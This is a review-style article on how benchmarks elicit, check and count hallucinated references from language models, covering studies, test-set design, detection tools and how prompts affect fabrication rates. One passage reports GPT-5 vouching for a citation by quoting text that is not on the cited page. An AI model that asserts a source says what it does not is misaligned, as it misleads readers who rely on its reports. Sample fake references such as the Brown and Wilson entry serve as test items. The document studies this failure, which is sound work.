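# Benchmarking hallucinated references: how invented citations are elicited, checked and counted

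## What is a hallucinated reference, and why test models on it?

A hallucinated reference is one produced by a language model that describes a nonexistent work or gets the details of a real one wrong. An apparent example appeared in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, published in the Journal of Software Engineering in 2023. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) noticed the reference while auditing published papers for *GHOSTCITE*, and found no such article in Google Scholar, DBLP (an index of computer science publications) or other major databases.

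The entry looks mostly normal. It lists authors, title, journal and year in the usual order, and its subject, code watermarking, is a real field of research. Watermarking code means hiding a statistical mark in it so that someone can later tell where it came from, and *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) applies the idea to code that language models write. A suspicious reader might notice the two very ordinary names, a journal title anyone could guess, and the lack of a volume or page number. These details only hint that the reference is invented; the evidence is that a search for it found nothing. Xu and colleagues infer from the entry's form that a language model produced it, but they had no record of how the citing authors compiled their bibliography.

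A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, models encode patterns in their training data but do not reliably retain the data itself. The patterns are often strong enough to reproduce a famous paper's title and authors exactly. For an obscure paper, the model may fill the gaps with likely names and words. Both training and the usual scoring of tests tend to reward a plausible guess over "I don't know".

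How much a model has to guess depends on what it can consult. In closed-book answering, it has only what it learned in training. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four models this way. Under the most favorable prompt, 47.5% of the best model's references matched a real record. In answering with web search, the model sends queries to a search engine and reads the results before it replies. This helps it find works but does not guarantee correct details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave three search-enabled models the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic entries. Of the entries they returned, 50.9% were right in every field.

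Evaluators usually start checking a reference by looking up its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that identifies a scholarly work and links to its page online. If the reference has no DOI, or the DOI fails, they search a bibliographic index, a database of titles, authors, dates and places of publication. Evaluators often use three indexes. Crossref publishes records of works whose DOIs publishers have registered through it. OpenAlex is an open index that also covers material without a Crossref DOI. Semantic Scholar adds computer science and biomedical papers that Crossref may cover thinly (Naser, 2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*).

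### Four ways for a reference to fail

The Brown and Wilson entry is a fabricated reference, meaning that the work does not exist. Some papers call this a "phantom" or "ghost" citation.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. For example, another NeurIPS 2025 paper cites a real paper, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", but credits it to nine people who did not write it. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report this in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, an investigation by a company that sells software for detecting such references.

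Evaluators disagree about when a corrupted reference counts as fabricated, so this entry could raise the fabrication rate in one study but not in another. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, accepted a work as real only if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, so by their rule the entry is fabricated. *CiteCheck* (2026) puts a reference with entirely different authors in the same "major" class as a paper that does not exist. The software that Xu and colleagues built compares only titles, so it would accept the entry as valid.

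A wrong detail also doesn't prove that a model was involved. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same incorrect title. They think the error may come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions.

In an unsupported citation, the work exists and its details may all be correct, but it does not say what the writer cites it for. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents a system that writes and checks papers, tests the system's checker on a clear example planted for the purpose. A sentence about robust loss functions, which are training objectives that tolerate mislabeled data, cites a paper on loss correction, a different remedy for the same problem. Looking up the cited paper to confirm that it exists and that its details are correct would not reveal the error.

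This failure can be common even where fabrication is rare. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers citations that three models gave in answers to open biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to a real record, one grading model marked 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and another marked 10.6%. People also make this mistake without AI. One published case in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) is a paper that thousands of unrelated studies cite because of a fault in the DOI system.

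Finally, a web link can be dead even though the page once existed, and the user sees the same error message as for an invented address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it had none.

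Of 4,121 links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, 10.1% were dead, but only 3.5% had no archived copy. For GPT-4.1 with search, a smaller share of its 336 links were dead (5.4%), but none of those had ever been archived. Counting dead links alone would therefore make the agent look like the worse fabricator. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test will count a real page as invented if the archive never captured it.

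### What a lookup can settle

Evaluators like to test models on references because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't, and they can usually find out which by searching. Rao and Callison-Burch describe bibliographic details as one of the few kinds of model output that anyone can verify against an authoritative record. For example, anyone can follow a DOI to check that it leads to the right paper.

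Most other claims take judgment to check. To grade a sentence about whether a drug helps older patients, someone has to find the studies, weigh them, and decide how strong a wording they justify. Even checking whether a given page supports a given sentence is hard to automate. In one legal test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed a correct page number from 364 to 371, a page that lacks the quoted language. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that is not on the page. In about two-thirds of the cases where it wrongly accepted an altered citation, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained text that was not there.

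Checking references by lookup is convenient but narrow. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A benchmark that only looks references up tests whether they exist, so a model could score perfectly and still cite the wrong papers throughout.

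It can also be hard to establish whether a cited work exists. Indexes often lack theses, technical reports, workshop papers, and many older books and small journals. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a citation their software cannot match online may still be real, since archival and unpublished documents may leave no trace there. Xu and colleagues describe a harder case, a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips from heat maps. Google Scholar shows a consistent group of researchers citing it, but the team could not find the article, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal. They suspect it may be an internal or restricted document but still count it as a ghost citation.

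Some evaluators label such cases "unresolved", meaning that the software can neither confirm nor reject the reference. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, but could not decide the other 15. Evaluators who count unresolved references as fake will therefore mislabel some real papers, while excluding these references will miss many invented ones.

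*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. In November 2026, İlter issued a corrected version that puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012. Most of the citations originally counted as phantoms referred to real works, but the software had garbled the references while reading PDF files. For the new audit, İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand. These included the 13 fabrications, 79 items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, and 19 real publications missing from the indexes.

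Lookup can also approve a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning that they combined pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of these had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a tool that checked only whether the identifier worked would have approved them.

### Two studies from 2023

ChatGPT's invented references drew attention within months of its release in November 2022. Walters and Wilder counted six earlier studies, most of them in medicine, which together found that 51% of 732 references were fabricated. Their own study covered a wider range of subjects and compared two generations of ChatGPT.

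In the first week of April 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on 42 questions of the kind first-year university students write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge or the health effects of e-cigarettes. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. This produced 84 papers with 636 references. They searched for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat and other databases, and on publishers' websites. Before declaring an article fabricated, they also browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

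| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, as a share of all references | 55% | 18% |
| With a substantive error, as a share of the real references | 43% | 24% |
| Real and free of substantive errors, as a share of all references | 26% | 62% |

The last row is calculated from Walters and Wilder's other figures, and it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the bibliography. The often-quoted 18% for GPT-4 leaves out corrupted references. Including them raises the share of hallucinated references to 38%. The most frequent errors in the real references were wrong years, volumes and page numbers. The fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, so recognizing the journal did not help readers spot them. Both models fabricated 70% of their book chapter references, although the sample contained only 33 of these.

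These percentages describe models that were replaced long ago. A more recent test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, used questions based on orthopedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were fabricated. Fewer than half of the references were correct in all seven details the researchers checked. Wrong or missing details were far more common than fabrication in this test, though its topics and prompts differ too much from those used in 2023 for a direct comparison.

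In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed studying invented references as a "model organism" for hallucination in general, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about heredity. They reasoned that invented references are frequent and easy to classify, and that a title in the training data will probably also turn up in a web search, since publishers want people to find their articles.

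The study asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. It then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labeled the title hallucinated if nothing came back. Four experts checked a sample of 100, and each agreed with the Bing labels on at least 99. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were hallucinated, 59.6% of ChatGPT's, and between 66.2% and 76.7% for GPT-3 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4's rate is well over twice the 18% that Walters and Wilder measured in the same year, but they asked for essays on broad topics instead of bare lists on specialized ones, and used different rules for what counts as real.

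The main experiment tested whether a model could expose its own inventions without looking anything up. The obvious approach is to ask directly whether a paper exists. Agrawal and colleagues did this ten times per title and took the share of "yes" answers as a score. They also tried an indirect question, borrowed from detectives who interview witnesses separately:

1. Ask the model who wrote the paper, in three separate conversations.
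2. Have the same model estimate, from 0 to 100%, how far the lists of authors overlap.
3. Average the estimates. A high score suggests a real paper, a low one an invention.

If a model is asked several times who wrote a real paper it has learned about, it should name the same people each time. The names should vary if the paper is invented, because the model has to make them up. In the researchers' example, a model answers "yes" whenever they ask whether a certain survey on communication complexity exists, but names different authors each time they ask who wrote it.

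The method worked fairly well on the stronger models. The researchers measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect question scored 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect question beat every direct one. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but no method was effective on the smaller Llama models.

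Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the model can in a sense be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference, so part of the remedy may lie in how models generate text rather than in how developers train them. The evidence is suggestive at best. Consistent answers about authorship show that the model associates a title with particular names, not that it knows the paper exists. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times, because they had written the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The researchers call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and note that anyone who only wants to catch fakes would do better to check an index.

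Later results favor the indirect approach over asking models directly. Xu and colleagues had 13 newer models judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. This test was harder because authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid references. Checking whether a model repeats a reference has worked better. Naser ran each prompt three times on ten models and found that 88.9% of the references a model gave at least twice were real, compared with 58% of all references.

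## How are the test sets built?

A fact-sensitive dataset is a set of test items whose answers can be marked right or wrong by checking specific details, such as a title, an author or a date. Many essays could answer a question about Stonehenge well, so an essay question on that topic is not fact-sensitive on its own. It becomes fact-sensitive when the evaluator asks for sources and grades only those.

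Evaluators use such datasets in two ways. In a generation benchmark, the model writes references and the evaluator checks them. In a detection benchmark, the evaluator supplies a mix of real and fake references, and a model or tool must tell them apart. The real references matter as much as the fakes, because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a set containing only fakes. When Xu and colleagues had models judge references, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored best because it rejected all 50 invalid ones, but it also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

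The table shows how an evaluator could turn one topic, watermarking for language models, into three test items. Both papers in it are real.

| Test item | What the model receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, famous paper | Who wrote "A Watermark for Large Language Models"? | Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen, Katz, Miers and Goldstein |
| Generation, niche paper | Who wrote "Marking Code Without Breaking It"? | Kim, Park and Han |
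| Detection, altered reference | Is this reference correct? Alex Brown and James Wilson, "A Watermark for Large Language Models", International Conference on Machine Learning, 2023 | Fake: the title, conference and year are right, but the authors are wrong |

Many later papers cite the famous paper, so its authors' names probably appear many times in a model's training data. The niche paper may appear there once or not at all. If the model's training ended before the niche paper came out and the model cannot search, its best answer is "I don't know". The label on the altered reference assumes that authors are checked as well as titles.

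### Where the questions come from

To repeat the same request across models and fields, Xu and colleagues used a fixed template that names a field and a representative paper and asks for 10, 20 or 30 related references in that field. They took the 40 fields from the computer science categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The team repeated each request until it had asked for 120 references, which took twelve requests at 10 references each or four at 30. They ran every combination with and without web search and step-by-step reasoning. In all, they requested about 375,000 references from 13 models and got back 331,809 in a form their software could read.

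Fixed blocks of references make the comparison between models fair, but few people ask for references this way. Xu and colleagues therefore call their rates a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as estimates of everyday use. Borrowing arXiv's classes also brings in categories that people are unlikely to search for, such as "General Literature" and "Other Computer Science". Naming a paper in the prompt can also lead a model to build false references from it. In artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 failed the check, and most combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

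Zhao and colleagues started from questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim. They collected 240 candidates from publicly accessible academic materials, screened them for suitability, and drew 144 at random. They fixed the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, so that anyone can reproduce the selection. The draw took 24 questions from each of six groups:

- software engineering and computer science
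- natural sciences
- medicine and health
- social sciences
- humanities
- interdisciplinary topics

Equal quotas stop one large field from dominating the average, though 24 questions are too few to rank the fields with confidence. Some questions come with keyword hints that steer the model toward a topic without naming any paper, so the model has no example title to copy. The researchers also prepared a range of publication years for each question, always ending in 2025, with a median length of five years. They chose recent years because models' knowledge of recent literature is weakest. Four models answered five versions of each question, producing 17,443 references.

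The benchmark in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, coding and research, each of which starts a conversation with follow-up questions. For the 250 research questions, the researchers selected arXiv articles and had a small model, GPT-5-mini, write a question from each abstract. Experts in the field then reviewed the questions.

Half of the articles have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. Citation counts are a proxy for how often a paper is likely to appear in a model's training data, and the gap between 30 and 1,000 keeps the two groups clearly apart. The lower limit of five presumably excludes papers that barely appear in training data, though Fan and colleagues do not explain it.

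All the articles date from 2023 or earlier, so that the models could have seen them in training. The earliest known training cutoff among the tested models is May 2024. The makers of the DeepSeek and GLM models have not published their cutoffs, so it is only an assumption that those models could have seen the articles.

A question drawn from a niche paper's abstract is not necessarily niche itself. One research question in the set is how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for the time until an event, handles incomplete observations. A model could answer that from any standard textbook and cite only famous works.

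### Questions with a fixed answer

In the test sets described so far, the model chooses which works to cite, and any real work passes an existence check. In REASONS, the dataset from *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), each question has a fixed correct answer. The dataset contains 12,723 citing sentences from 3,944 arXiv papers in 12 subject categories. In one task, the model receives a paper's title and must list its authors. In the other, it receives a sentence with the citation removed and must name the cited paper. It may answer "PASS" if it is unsure.

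The second task can be close to impossible. One example sentence describes a residual network with seven convolutional layers and a standard classifier. The expected answer is a 2017 paper on enlarging and sharpening small images, a topic the sentence does not mention. Several papers could fit such a sentence, and Tilwani and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be marked wrong for suggesting a better source than the one originally cited.

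They also count any answer that does not match the expected one as a hallucination, even if it names a real paper. Their error rates, often above 70% for this task without extra information, are therefore a poor measure of how often models invent works. When the system first retrieved documents from the dataset using a basic retriever, it gave wrong answers 87.6% of the time and declined to answer 5.0% of the time. With a better retriever, the error rate fell to 65.4%, but the system never declined.

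*CiteME* (Hochlehnert, Press and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of the ambiguity by using hand-picked passages that each clearly refer to one paper. Even so, people found the right paper only 69.7% of the time (Misra and Udandarao, 2026, *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*). Leading models of the time scored between 4.2% and 18.5%.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models for references that support false claims, such as the claim that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. This scientific-attribution test has 1,780 prompts and is one of nine tests in the benchmark. The researchers built 800 claims from Hetionet, a database of biological relationships, and 817 from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They took another 100 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence, and 62 from a collection of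 false beliefs about COVID-19.

Software extracts each title from the response and looks it up in Semantic Scholar. Ravichander and colleagues report how often a model answers, what share of the titles in its answers cannot be found, and a "utility" score, which for this test is the share of prompts that the model declines.

| Model | Prompts answered | Titles not found, average per answer | Utility |
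|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 3% | 72% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 33% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 62% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 56% | 0.27 |
| OLMo 7B | 95% | 75% | 0.05 |

Alpaca, a small early model, ranks first because it almost never answered. When it did, most of the titles it gave could not be found. The scoring also counts declining as always right, but real papers can support a false claim. A model that lists those papers gets no utility, even if it warns that later work refuted them. All 14 models tested are now old, so the design is more interesting than the ranking.

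### CiteAudit, a detection benchmark

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains a two-part test set of 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. The generated part contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes that the team made with the help of language models. The real-world part contains 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones that the team found in papers and records on OpenReview, Google Scholar, arXiv, bioRxiv and similar sites.

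To make a fake, the team took a verified reference and altered part of it:

- **Title (1,000 fakes).** They replaced a technical term with a related one, paraphrased the whole title, or had a model invent a new title in the same field.
- **Authors (1,000 fakes).** They added names, removed names, distorted names (for example, by swapping given and family names), or replaced the entire list.
- **Other details (500 fakes).** They changed the journal or conference, shifted the year, or supplied an invented or mismatched identifier such as a DOI.

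The label "fake" therefore covers much more than fabricated references. It includes references to real papers that leave out one author. The faulty references from published papers also include ordinary mistakes, and there is no evidence of which ones a model wrote.

To label each reference, the team first used a model with web search to gather evidence on it. At least two team members then independently checked the reference against scholarly databases, publishers' websites and institutional repositories, ignoring formatting differences and missing page numbers. If they disagreed, the whole team discussed the reference and dropped it if they still could not agree. Dropping these references makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, since a tool in ordinary use will also be given references that nobody can resolve.

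Shi and colleagues tested seven existing systems and their own tool. Their tool extracts a reference's details and compares them with references it has already verified. If that fails, it searches the web and then scholarly databases, and a language model judges the evidence. The percentages below come from the counts Shi and colleagues report. A false alarm is a real reference that the system calls fake.

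| System | Fakes caught, generated part | False alarms, generated part | Fakes caught, real-world part | False alarms, real-world part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
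| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| The team's own tool | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

The team's tool has the best balance in both parts, but the comparison favors it because the tool always searches. Shi and colleagues found that the general-purpose models did not reliably search, even when told to.

They also argue that the two parts give consistent results, which would mean the generated fakes are a good substitute for natural ones. Their statistical test covers only the share of fakes that GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught. That share is the same in both parts, but GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17.4% in one to 47.0% in the other. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in one part and 1,379 of the 2,889 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved sharply in the opposite direction.

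For Mixtral, Llama, Qwen and Gemini, the false-alarm rates in the two parts differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, which is odd because chance alone would usually produce a difference of about one point between samples of this size.

The team instructs its judging model to accept a reference once the title and authors match, to tolerate shortened author lists, and to allow small differences in year. The instructions do not include the DOI. Under these rules, many of the 500 fakes with altered details should pass, yet the tool missed only 72 of all 2,500 fakes. The published scores do not show which kinds of fake it missed. An independent rerun would help before anyone relies on the ranking.

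The proportion of fakes in a test set also affects how useful a tool looks. Gemini 3 Pro caught the same share of fakes in both parts and wrongly flagged real references at almost the same rate. But 78.6% of the references it flagged in the generated part were fake, compared with 46.0% in the real-world part, because fakes make up 41% of the generated part and only 14% of the real-world part. Fakes are much rarer in most published work. If the team's tool performed as it did in the real-world part, it would catch about 12 of the 13 fabrications among the 9,012 references in İlter's corrected audit and wrongly flag about 460 real references.

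Misra and Udandarao built a detection set by giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick requests such as "survey key works in X" and collecting about 200 references from the responses. Two people labeled each reference valid, partially valid or hallucinated. The partially valid label separates corrupted references from fabricated ones. The set contains errors that models actually make, whereas an evaluator who alters real references has to guess at them. However, the set is small, and only a few dozen of its references are hallucinated.

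### Choices that shift the result

Open requests let a model choose its own references, so it can stick to famous papers. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the real references that recurred most often were famous ones, such as the paper that introduced U-Net, a widely used network for analyzing medical images. A low hallucination rate on open requests may therefore show only that a model knows the best-known papers in a field, and the rate is likely to be higher for specialist literature.

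Every benchmark that compares fields finds large differences between them. Xu and colleagues found average rates of invalid references from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. The rate for DeepSeek, the most accurate model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in "Other Computer Science". In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 18.7% of references in the social sciences matched a real record, compared with 12.0% across all fields. Tilwani and colleagues report that models given no extra information answered wrongly 71.3% of the time in computer vision and 96.1% of the time in research on biomolecules.

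The reasons for these gaps are less certain. REASONS contains 3,437 citing sentences from computer vision but only 27 on biomolecules, although Tilwani and colleagues say the gap between well-represented and specialized fields remained when they equalized the sample sizes. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the choice of representative paper may matter as much as the field. The most frequent real reference for graphics was a celebrated paper on rendering 3D scenes, while for networking it was a specialist paper on routing traffic between satellites. The networking prompts may have named that specialist paper, which would have pushed the models toward much more obscure literature.

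The prompts in these sets are in English, and Misra and Udandarao list other languages only as future work. Someone who asks for sources in Portuguese or Hindi therefore cannot use the published rates to predict how often the references will be invented.

Whether a model can answer a question can depend on its training cutoff. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. Zhao and colleagues choose year ranges that target this weakness, while Fan and colleagues avoid it by using papers from 2023 or earlier. Zhao's design tests what a model does when it has little to draw on, and Fan's tests how well it recalls what it probably saw in training, so their rates are not comparable, even for the same model.

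Leakage occurs when test items and their answers end up in a model's training data. Some overlap is harmless in a closed-book test, since a model can only cite papers it encountered in training. Overlap becomes a problem when a test has a fixed answer that the model can memorize. Tilwani and colleagues warn that models may have memorized some author lists from the arXiv papers behind REASONS. They consider the sentence task less exposed to leakage, but the citing papers are also on arXiv, so a model may have been trained on the sentence together with its bibliography.

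Open requests for references are harder to leak because they have no single right answer. Detection sets may become less reliable with age. Invented references in published papers can enter the training data of later models, and Xu and colleagues worry that those models will repeat them. A model might also classify a fake reference as real because it appeared in the training data.

Finally, a test can become so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Fan and colleagues argue that this has happened to older tests of factual accuracy. SimpleQA consists of short questions with one undisputed answer, and GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% of them right. About 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong, so later models can gain only roughly two points. On LongFact, which grades long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around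 1% even without search.

Fan and colleagues responded by choosing niche material and adding follow-up questions. This makes the differences between models visible again, but the rates they report describe difficult questions rather than everyday use. The questions may also become easier for later models because, as they note, what counts as niche depends on a model's training data and cutoff.

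## Which ordinary requests make models invent references?

A request that contains nothing false can still lead a model to invent references. Someone who asks for eight recent papers on a narrow topic may be asking for more than the model knows, and a model that still lists eight has to invent the rest. Prompts that already contain an invented title or author are a separate problem.

### One question asked five ways

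To measure how much the request matters, Zhao and colleagues put each of their 144 questions to four models in five versions:

- Baseline: write one academic paragraph with exactly five references.
- Date window: do the same, but cite only works from a given range of years.
- Survey: write an overview of related work, sorted into three or four approaches, with eight references.
- Non-disclosure: follow the baseline, but do not claim access to memorized training documents. This imitates a rule that a commercial writing assistant might have.
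- Combined: follow the date, survey and non-disclosure instructions at once, with eight references.

The models could not look anything up. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero so that chance would contribute little to the differences between versions. The table gives the share of references that the team's software matched to a real record.

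| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Date window | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

At baseline, Claude gave two confirmed references out of five for a typical question. Qwen and Llama gave none for a typical question under most versions.

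The date window worsened the results for Claude and GPT-4o far more than any other single change to the prompt. Many of the unconfirmed references were unresolved rather than labeled fabricated, but the fabricated share also rose, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude. The team also estimated the results if all the unresolved references split the same way as the 35 they had checked by hand. Real references would then make up between 6% and 52% of the total, depending on the model and the prompt, and each change to the prompt would still move the results in the same direction as before.

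Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so its training data could not have included papers from 2025, the last year in every window. But the windows also included earlier years, and the models could have met the request by citing only papers from those years, which they rarely managed to do.

Asking for a survey raised Claude's confirmed share by 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 16.2), did not clearly change GPT-4o's, and lowered Qwen's and Llama's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude had enough real references to draw on. A broad overview also lets a model cite famous works more freely than a question about the evidence for one claim does. The survey version asked for eight references instead of five, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of the larger number. Still, Claude's improvement suggests that asking for more references does not always lead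 to more invention.

The non-disclosure rule made little difference, and part of the drop may come from how the references were checked. Models left out DOIs more often under this rule, by 11.4 percentage points in Llama's case, and a reference without a DOI is harder to confirm even if the work is real.

### Why a format check misses the problem

When Zhao and colleagues imposed the date window on its own, only 0.1% to 2.6% of the models' references fell outside it. The models also kept supplying roughly the number of references requested. In the combined version, Qwen gave an average of 7.56 references per question, or about 1,090 in total, and the software appears to have confirmed one of them.

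A format check covers only the reference itself. It can test whether the title, authors, journal and year are present, and whether the year is between, say, 2021 and 2025. It doesn't test whether the work exists, so a model can satisfy the date requirement by writing any year in that range. The invented article by Brown and Wilson, dated 2023, would pass.

The invented references that Zhao and colleagues examined by hand also looked plausible. Some paired a real journal or conference with a title it had never published. Others combined the surnames of researchers in the right field who had never written a paper together, gave a DOI that looked valid but was not, or nearly matched the title of a real paper. Each detail looks fine on its own, so an evaluator has to look up the whole reference.

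A date window might also lead a model to give a real, older paper a later year. The team's scoring would usually label such a reference unresolved because the year would not match. Under the date window, Claude's unresolved share rose by 7 percentage points and its fabricated share by 19, so changed dates probably explain only a small part of the drop.

### Recent papers against famous ones

Naser found the same weakness in ten other models, using 101 topics from four fields. Naser's "seminal" request asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, without specifying dates, and the "recent" request asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. By Naser's count, 74.1% of the references were hallucinated for recent requests and 55.0% for seminal ones. All ten models did worse on recent requests, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

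Both figures are well above the study's overall rate of 41.7% (29,028 of 69,557 references). The overall rate is lower because it includes answers to more than one kind of prompt. Naser's appendix shows that besides asking models to recall papers, Naser gave them lists of candidate papers and told them to select five without adding any others. Naser does not give a separate rate for the selection prompts, but it must be below 41.7% to bring the average down that much.

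The published totals suggest how many such prompts there were. The 15,150 responses are 1,515 per model. Recent and seminal requests account for 606 of these (101 topics, two requests, three runs), and a control without references for another 303. That leaves 606 prompts with a list per model. At five papers each, they would have produced about 30,000 references across the ten models, more than two-fifths of the total. The 41.7% therefore mixes recall from memory with selection from a list, and is too low as a measure of recall alone. The mixture also complicates Naser's ranking of the models.

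In another respect, all these rates are too high, because Naser's software required a close match. Of the references it labeled hallucinated, 58.3% were near matches that Naser considers likely to be real papers. Counting those as real would cut the overall rate to 17.4%. Naser does not report separate rates for recent and seminal requests under this looser rule. The finding that recent requests are riskier is fairly secure, since it held for every model, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

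In Xu and colleagues' test, which did not ask for recent papers, the rate of invalid references also rose with the date of the reference, to almost 99% for 2025. These are the dates the models wrote, because an invented paper has no real publication date. The trend probably arises both because models know recent work poorly and because they tend to put recent dates on the references they invent. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can have included few papers from 2025.

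### Obscure topics

A paper's obscurity doesn't depend only on its age, so it has to be tested separately. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation counts to measure how well known papers were. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, entries for highly cited papers matched the true record much more closely (the correlation between similarity to the record and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75). Entries for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations were nearly word-perfect.

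This correlation leaves out the 19 fabricated references, because papers that do not exist have no citations. It shows that models get the details of famous papers wrong less often, but not that they fabricate more references when a topic is obscure.

The rate at which models invent references can vary with the topic. Naser describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also describes a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which hallucination rates passed 80% for prompts that referred to lower-income countries.

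Naser's rates ranged from 26.6% for language processing and AI to 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this gap to AI researchers posting much of their work openly online, where developers collect training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Indexes may also cover some fields better than others, which would affect the rates even if the models performed equally well in every field.

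According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), models get a paper's title and first author right more often as its citation count rises (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50), but there is almost no correlation for the year (0.04). Requests for papers from a particular period therefore rely on a detail that models can get wrong even for well-known work.

### Fixed numbers and other strict demands

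Asking for more references at once does not seem to make each one less reliable. Xu and colleagues requested 10, 20 or 30 at a time and found no consistent effect on the hallucination rate. At the same rate, a longer list still contains more invented references.

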